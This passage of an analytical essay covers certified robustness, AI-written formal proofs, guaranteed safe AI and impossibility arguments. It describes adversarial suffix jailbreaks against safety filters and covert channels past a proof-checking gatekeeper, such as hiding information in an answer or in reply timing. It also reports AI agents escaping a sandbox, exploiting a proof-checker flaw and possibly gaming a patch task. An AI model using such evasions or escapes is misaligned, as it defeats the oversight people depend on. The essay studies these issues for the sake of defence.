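Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the picture and used a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same answer, that limit is about 0.99993, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the method can't certify a radius above about 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise.

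On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying each copy. These certificates cover the vote, not the underlying network, so a company that saves computation by running the network only once per picture has no guarantee.

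### What a certified distance means

A radius of 1.16 limits the total change to a picture whose brightness values run from 0 to 1. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, each can change by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white produces a distance of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is outside the certified radius. Shifting the whole picture one pixel sideways usually produces a much larger distance, though few people would notice the shift.

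The certificate therefore supports a claim about faint tampering, but does little to support a claim that a car's camera can cope with a sticker on a road sign.

Pictures that are a tiny distance apart at least look the same to people, but there is no comparably agreed way to measure the distance between texts. If we count changed words, "Take these pills with alcohol" is only one word away from "Never take these pills with alcohol", while a paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. We could instead compare the numerical representations that a language model gives to each text, but then the guarantee depends on how well that model captures meaning.

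Certificates for language models tend to cover narrow kinds of attack. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues consider an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then without the last token, then without the last two, and so on up to $d$. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter catches 90% of plain harmful requests, the defence catches at least 90% of them when tokens are added. For 20 tokens this takes 21 runs of the filter, each of which could wrongly flag a harmless prompt. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it relies on the filter's classification of what is harmful.

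### OSS-Verify

Ordinary programs are easier to specify, since nobody wants a program to crash or read memory it shouldn't. Many open-source projects already test for these errors by *fuzzing*, which means running code on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs the tests for them, and each project supplies a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes each input to some of the project's functions.

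Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents OSS-Verify, a joint project with the company Theorem that turns these tests into theorems. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash if it uses memory incorrectly.
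2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate the specification, which is roughly that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any of it by hand.
3. Anthropic's Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new specification, and Claude has to prove that one.

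An agent could cheat at the last step by "fixing" a library so that it does nothing. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited all the patches.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points (the harness functions where testing starts) in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, among the vulnerabilities. It also reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*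 (2026). By comparison, verifying seL4 took about twenty person-years.

The theorem for each entry point is that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes and for every memory layout and Linux response that the model allows. Some harnesses also check that the library gives correct results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. For those harnesses, the same theorem proves that the check always succeeds.

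The formal model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget on a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors, and the proof doesn't cover the compiler that produces their version. The bug fixes apply more widely, because a mistake in a library's source code usually affects every compiled version. Anthropic and Theorem are publishing the proofs for the targets that needed no patches, so outsiders can check them.

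### A client that reads twice

Lim and colleagues argue that a harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls a library in only one way. They illustrate this with a small library whose three functions open a stream of data, read the next part of it, and close it. The library tracks the stream's total length, `cap`, and the current position, `pos`.

If a client asks for more bytes than remain, the read function should reduce the request to `cap - pos`. In the example, the function mistakenly reduces it only to `cap`. The two limits are the same on the first read, when `pos` is 0. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so it never crashes. OSS-Verify can prove this for every input under 64 megabytes.

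Now suppose a client opens a stream of 64 bytes and makes two 40-byte reads, which the library is supposed to allow. After the first read, the position is 40 and 24 bytes remain. The second request is still below the limit of 64, so the function copies all 40 bytes. The last 16 come from memory beyond the end of the data. This *out-of-bounds read* can crash the program or expose whatever is stored there. The theorem is still true because it covers only a program that reads once.

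The real harnesses leave out much more than repeated calls. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs and found that the harness used, on average, 22.1% of the library's functions. They then had AI agents write *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of instructions. One byte might select "open", "read" or "close", and the next might set how much to read. The harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Every legal order of calls then corresponds to some input, so a proof about all inputs would cover every well-behaved client. These harnesses use 89.3% of the functions on average:

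| Library | Functions used by the fuzz harness | Functions used by the verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100% |
| libpcap (network traffic) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON (data files) | 6.5% | 100% |

So far these harnesses are mainly a challenge to other researchers, because proofs about them are much harder. In the example, a prover would need the invariant that `pos` never exceeds `cap`, and a proof that every call preserves it. The faulty read breaks it by moving `pos` to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so attempting the proof would expose the bug.

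The new harnesses also become part of the trusted base, since a harness that wrongly excludes a legal call would hide any bug in that call. Lim and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each has more than 2,000 functions and would need a harness too large to review properly.

Their criticism is about what people will infer from the proofs, and it is right. The proofs show that 239 test programs can't crash on any input under 64 megabytes in the modelled environment, so "Claude verified 123 libraries" would be a misleading summary. The result is still valuable, because fuzz harnesses often target the code that reads untrusted files, where memory errors are most dangerous. It is also much stronger than fuzzing the same harness, which covers only the inputs tried.

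People who sell or study verification give similar warnings. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs, but that a fully automated run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

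### Proofs from contradictory conditions

A proof can also succeed because its conditions contradict one another. "If $x$ is above 3 and below 2, this program never crashes" is true of every program, since no $x$ meets the conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker will accept the theorem. Such a guarantee is vacuous, which can be hard to spot when the conditions are complicated.

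Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found an example while using AI agents to translate NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. Entry 7.13.5 is about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. It orders the infinitely many zeros in the upper right quarter of the plane by increasing distance from the origin, and gives a formula for the approximate position of those far along in the order.

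The Lean version also assumed a list of all these zeros, but with each one further to the *right* than the one before. No such list exists, because there are zeros arbitrarily close to the left edge of the quarter. Whichever zero comes first, another is further left and has no place in the list. The conditions were therefore contradictory, and the proof Lean accepted could have proved any other formula. Language models that compared the Lean statement with the original rated it faithful, as did every other checking method in the study.

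A *vacuity check* replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict one another. The check needs a finished proof and raises many false alarms. Mei and Douglas's vacuity checks flagged 12 of 617 statements from research-level projects, and experts found 4 of those 12 to be defective. A proof can also pass the check and still be vacuous in ways it doesn't detect.

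Checking whether a rule holds only trivially is an older idea than AI-written proofs. Ilan Beer and colleagues developed it in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), for software that examines every state a hardware design can reach. For example, the rule that every request eventually gets a reply holds trivially if the design never makes a request. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed trivially in the first runs on a new design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem. They also had the software produce an example in which the rule holds non-trivially, such as a request followed by a reply, which shows that the rule's conditions can be met.

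Ordinary automated checks can be vacuous too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) credit Beer and colleagues with the idea of vacuity and apply it to the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They found 47 faulty checks in their own software, all of which had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it detected only citations to law reports it was programmed to recognize, so an agent could pass by citing an invented case in any other law report.

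### A memory bug beneath a verified program

Even when the specification is right and the conditions are consistent, another part of the trusted base can be wrong. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude look for bugs. Claude ran the program about 106 million times over roughly 19 hours.

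No memory errors were found in lean-zip's own code, but one was found in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes. It holds this total as a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero after $2^{64} - 1$. If a program requests $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the total wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program can write far more than that into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault.

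The theorem about compression is still correct. It describes mathematical functions on data of any size up to the limit, and a memory fault in C++ doesn't change what those functions return. The bug breaks the application link, because anyone who runs the program also relies on the runtime to store data as the model assumes. Every version of Lean up to that point had the fault, so it affects more than lean-zip, but there is no sign that it led Lean's checker to accept a false proof.

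Claude also found that a small ZIP file could crash the program if the file's stated size was several exabytes. The code that reads ZIP archives used the stated size without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about that code, so the bug was not a failure of the trusted base. The theorem about compressing and decompressing wouldn't have helped, since it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send any file.

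Proofs about complete compiled programs, like those in OSS-Verify, can protect against faults like the one in the runtime. The runtime's instructions would be part of the program, so the prover would have to show that they are safe too. The trusted base would still include the formal models of the processor and Linux, the proof checker, and the computer that runs the checker.

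## Can a whole AI system be proved safe, or proved impossible to certify?

The theorems in OSS-Verify describe what a program does inside a computer. Some researchers want to extend such proofs to everything an AI system does in the world. Others cite computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, as proof that nobody can ever certify an AI system as safe. Both groups rely on sound mathematics but sometimes claim more than it supports.

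### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that its developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees. They would build each guarantee from three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
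- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A proof needs a world model to cover outcomes, for instance that a tank never overflows. Otherwise it can cover only the system's outputs, for instance that a controller never opens a valve more than halfway.

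Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | None, or a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in every context |
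| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser, because it also allows an estimate that would approach a true upper limit if the computer ran forever but can be too low at any finite time.

The paper's examples vary just as much. One is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one. Another is a "climate agent" whose plans would verifiably stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

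Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote that paper, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Its subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities like a human's). They want the proofs to extend down to hardware, such as chips that provably stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time.

### The premises of the argument

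Let $W$ be the set of everything that could happen, according to the world model, once the system is running. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes the specification accepts, and $R$ the set of everything that could really happen. The verifier proves that $W \subseteq S$. If $R \subseteq W$ as well, then $R \subseteq S$, so whatever really happens will meet the specification. To conclude that the system is safe, we need four premises:

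1. The world model allows for everything that could really happen and that matters for safety.
2. Everything the specification accepts is safe in the ordinary sense.
3. Someone can actually produce the proof, or a useful limit on the probability of failure.
4. The deployed system is the one in the proof, and it affects the world only in ways the model includes.

Tegmark and Omohundro also need the premise that nothing short of proof would be good enough.

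### The gap between model and world

Smith described the basic difficulty in the 1985 essay that recounts the false missile alarm at Thule. A model describes the world at some level of abstraction and leaves out the rest. A computer that steers a ship acts on the world itself, including whatever the model left out. Smith argued that logicians have a theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

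Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers similar objections. One critic, Andrew Dickson, points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof about the physical landing. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need impossibly detailed measurements of the initial conditions, and that a guarantee could at best cover a rough approximation over a short time.

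Ammann replies that the model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature. If that limit is correct, engineers can rely on it without knowing the actual temperature. Similarly, a model can include every starting condition that fits the available measurements. In the notation above, $W$ may be much larger than $R$, as long as it contains $R$.

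This answers the demand for exact measurements well. But a model that allows anything to happen is also true, and nobody can use it to prove a system safe. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, called the claim that this is feasible "risible" in a comment on Ammann's post.

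Whether a whole AI system can be proved safe probably depends on the domain. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest having the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for all of them. That could work for pedestrians near a car, because they can only move so fast, but the set seems hard to define for people reading a chatbot's advice.

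In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the more general objection that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, since writing an assumption down lets other people criticise it but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

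Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI carrying out a plan only needs to predict what will happen along the path it has chosen, and can correct its mistakes on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every path. The AI's own knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

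They do show how uncertainty about the model could enter the guarantee. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If each step takes a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, this gives about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. If $\epsilon$ is one in a billion, it gives about 97% for a year. The real probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But $\epsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, and tests can rarely establish a figure as small as one in a billion.

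Developers could also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer mode if the data stops matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but says it would be pointless if we had a real guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring can show when it isn't. Monitoring won't help, though, if the first sign of a mismatch is the accident itself.

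### What counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define. Developers can often find a measurable stand-in that tracks harm well in normal situations, but a capable system that optimises for it may find cases where the stand-in no longer tracks harm.

Ammann answers that a specification can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining everything people value. This makes the premise about specifications much more plausible but narrows the claim. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

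Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the two arguments often come from different people. Even so, a reader who combines them will expect guarantees where nobody has shown that they are possible. Ammann argues that protecting power grids, water supplies and software would reduce the damage that a hostile AI could do. That is a strong reason to fund the work, but it doesn't establish that any AI is safe.

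In the dispute about DNA synthesis machines, the difficulty of the proof depends heavily on the choice of specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticised the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied in the comments on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. He said that under their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else.

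Such a proof seems feasible. The machine also avoids the main weakness of the string filter, which lets through any harmful message that its list doesn't cover. Because the machine makes only the sequences on its permitted list, a gap in that list blocks useful research instead of letting something dangerous through. The claim that the permitted sequences are safe still rests on the board's knowledge of biology.

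But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit for any given sequence. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to this system. As a partial shortcut, Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for the sake of caution. However, a DNA sequence can also encode a toxin, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

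### Gatekeepers around an unverified model

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. They propose leaving the model unverified and putting a *gatekeeper* between it and the world. The model must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

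This plan needs AI that can write proofs, and the 6.5 million lines of Lean about Signal's software suggest that such AI now exists. But the proof checker also has to be right, and Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed four faults in 2026 that could make its checker accept invalid proofs, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement. Dickson responds to the hope that AI will help by arguing that the hardest work is modelling and specification, where a proof checker can't tell whether the AI got it right. Ammann therefore wants AI to help human experts write the world models instead of writing them alone.

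Gatekeepers also help with Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one that nobody has verified and a simple, cautious backup. Before each step, software checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later, and if it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The software therefore needs to check the advanced controller only a few steps ahead, however long the system runs. This works if there is a safe state to return to. A self-driving car can usually pull over and stop, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions that an AI has already published.

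A clever AI could also hide harmful information inside a correct answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. One reader pointed out that the AI might still send information through the timing of its reply. The gatekeeper's proof would remain valid, but the AI would be affecting the world in a way the model left out.

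Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can help, but they add assumptions, such as that signing keys stay secret, which failed when keys were stolen from Intel processors.

### Is proof the only path?

Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. He concludes that any approach that works against such AI must use formal methods. Experience in software security gives this argument some support, since attackers keep finding flaws in carefully tested programs.

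The evidence for "only" is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but engineers also relied on safety margins and experience, and they didn't prove that any bridge would stand. A defender could correctly answer that bridges don't face an intelligent opponent looking for whatever the model left out, but such an opponent also makes the world model in a safety proof harder to trust.

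Ammann makes the weaker claim that the approach deserves serious investment as part of a wider effort but doesn't promise "100% safety". The arguments support this claim much better than they support Tegmark and Omohundro's.

### What ARIA has funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched it and Ammann now directs it. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to its updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

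The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do the work anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for building and checking models, specifications and proofs.

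ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls or plans physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general chat access. ARIA had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. The updated plan adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

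ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has also invited further proposals for software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Such proofs avoid most of the difficulties of modelling the physical world.

Some of the programme's work does concern the physical world. A team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. The results are mainly world models, and a guarantee about a real supply chain would also need a specification, a proof, and evidence that the models are accurate. Researchers at the University of Oxford are working on AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity use. The lack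 of safety guarantees has kept companies from adopting this technology.

Ammann cites an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as evidence that verified software can protect a physical machine. The programme's verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. These attacks tested whether someone could take over the software, not whether the helicopter would fly safely.

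ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that physical modelling failed. But the programme will now test the most disputed premise less than originally planned. Ammann intends to move towards physical systems as the tools improve.

### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that certifying AI as safe is mathematically impossible. They usually rely on Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem or on a consequence of it that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

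*Rice's theorem* applies to programs in any language that can express every computation. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that the program gives for each input. If such a property holds for some programs and not others, no program can always finish and correctly answer, for every program text it is given, whether the property holds.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. Strictly, it doesn't apply to actions during a run either, such as escaping from a sandbox, but the same method of proof works for those. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a simple version of this proof. An AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must make sure that they never "open the safe". For any computation $M$, one can write a program that runs $M$ silently and then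 opens the safe. This program is safe exactly when $M$ never finishes. A gatekeeper that judged every program correctly could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues had used the same construction in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), where the forbidden action is harming people. Their theorem rules out a method that stops every harmful program while letting every harmless one run. This is narrower than the title, which suggests that nobody can keep a superintelligent AI from doing harm. A method that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones may still be possible.

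The popular argument swaps the words "no" and "every." It starts from the theorem that no checker works for every program and ends with the false claim that, for every program, no checker works.

### A program that anyone can verify

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies, and every request goes through this program:

```
total = 0
repeat 10 times:
    read x
    if x is a whole number from 0 to 50:
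        pay x
        total = total + x
```

The program never pays out more than 500. To prove this, we show that after $i$ requests the total is at most $50i$. This is true at the start, when the total and $50i$ are both 0, and each request adds at most 50 to the total. After ten requests the total is therefore at most 500.

The proof covers every possible sequence of requests and assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds whether the agent is a superintelligence or a random number generator. It shows that spending is limited, but does not rule out the agent buying something dangerous for 40.

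The loop in this program can run only ten times. If every loop in a program has a fixed limit like this and the inputs have a limited size, the program has finitely many possible runs. A checker could in principle go through all of them, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. A language model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens is one of them. Its enormous size and the lack of a specification prevent anyone from proving that it is safe, but neither obstacle has anything to do with Rice's theorem.

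Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to any real computer, because a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. But Kang and Kim point out that there are too many states to check in practice. They conclude that engineers should design a system so that its safety can be proved, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

### Judging code that an AI agent writes

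The impossibility theorems matter more when an AI agent writes programs and a gatekeeper has to judge each one, because the gatekeeper can't choose which programs it gets. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with fixed rules that approves a program only if there is computer-checkable evidence. Suppose the rules never approve an unsafe program, and consider a program that searches for evidence that the rules approve it and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rules approved this program, it would find the evidence and open the safe, so the rules can't approve it. The program therefore never finds the evidence and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rules fail to approve. It is only slightly longer than the rule-checking software.

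When the question has a time limit, such as whether a program opens the safe within an hour, a gatekeeper can answer it by running the program in isolation for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is much faster than this in every case must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

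Adding a powerful AI doesn't remove these limits. Kang and Kim consider a system in which an AI suggests attacks on a program and a checker tries each one. If the system stops after some number of attempts, it will report finding nothing on infinitely many unsafe programs. A better AI finds more attacks, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

Isolating the program in a sandbox doesn't remove the need for a proof either, because the sandbox works only if every possible route out passes through something that blocks forbidden actions. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 got out through the package registry, a component with limited internet access that was used to download software.

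Pérez-Acle also examined 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a test of 128 steps missed none. So a fairly short test may be enough for programs that nobody designed to evade it, but someone who knows the test's length can write a program that becomes unsafe only after the test ends.

### What the impossibility theorems leave standing

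Passing tests proves that a program will never do something only if the tests cover every possible case. Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that no test can prove harmless. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether it ever opens the safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

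A fixed set of rules that never accepts an unsafe program in a general-purpose language must also reject some safe ones. How many it rejects depends on the rules. In an exhaustive study of tiny programs, Pérez-Acle found that a very crude rule, which rejects any program containing the forbidden instruction, accepted 72% of the safe programs with three states but only 47% of those with five.

Engineers already accept methods that reject some safe programs. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through a system called eBPF, which admits only programs it can prove safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with its own safety proof. Rejecting safe programs may matter less when an AI writes the code, because the AI can often rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to prove safe.

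## Does mathematics make readers trust a claim more than it should?

People who cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can certify an AI system are claiming more than the theorem shows. Readers may accept such arguments because they can't follow the mathematics, or because they assume that anyone who can prove a theorem has thought carefully about everything else. There is some evidence that mathematics impresses people in this way, but it is weaker than critics of such arguments often suggest.

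### The nonsense equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a pure mathematician, moved into social science and began to suspect that researchers there sometimes used mathematics mainly to impress. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this with 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects a job search, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

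One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation, both adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

The gain from the equation is a participant's rating of the abstract that had it, minus their rating of the other one. Half the participants saw the equation in each abstract, so any difference in quality between the abstracts cancels out on average. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard deviations that Eriksson reports:

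| Field of degree | People | Average gain | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The overall effect is real but small compared with the variation between individuals, whose gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since those who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have protected some people, but the experiment didn't test this directly, and people with technical degrees differ from others in many ways.

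There seems to be no published direct replication of the nonsense-equation experiment. The closest research concerns irrelevant neuroscience in explanations of psychology. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that neuroscience and greater length each independently made people more satisfied with an explanation. The nonsense equation came in an added sentence, and no participant saw an added sentence without mathematics, so some of the gain may be due to length.

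Length can sway experts too. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* describes a randomised trial in which 458 conference reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers) judged the quality of a review. Those who saw a version padded with useless text gave it an average score of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the original. But length can't easily explain why people with technical degrees didn't rate the longer abstract higher, unless they liked the length and disliked the nonsense about equally.

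The neuroscience effect doesn't always appear either. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience.

Most reviewers of AI papers have technical degrees, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a meaningless equation would impress them. But they seldom see meaningless equations. Noticing that a true theorem, like the one about the string filter, doesn't support the claim beside it is a different skill, which Eriksson didn't test. A technical degree may also be of limited help outside its own field, such as when a machine-learning researcher reviews a paper built on a cryptographic definition. AI safety claims also reach journalists and policymakers, many of whom have degrees in the fields where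 the equation did raise ratings.

### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for writing that looks like mathematical theory but has "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". For example, a paper might define "unsafe output" as any message containing a listed string, prove a theorem about unsafe output in that sense, and then discuss the result as if the term had its ordinary meaning.

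Lipton and Steinhardt applied the idea to machine learning. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not endorsing the practice. Lipton and Steinhardt write that even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers that a paper has technical depth.

Lipton and Steinhardt use the term *spurious theorem* for a theorem that serves as formal decoration, lending authority to experimental results. Their example, from Steinhardt's own work, is a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", a type of random process. They now say the discussion had limited relevance to the paper's learning algorithm but might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

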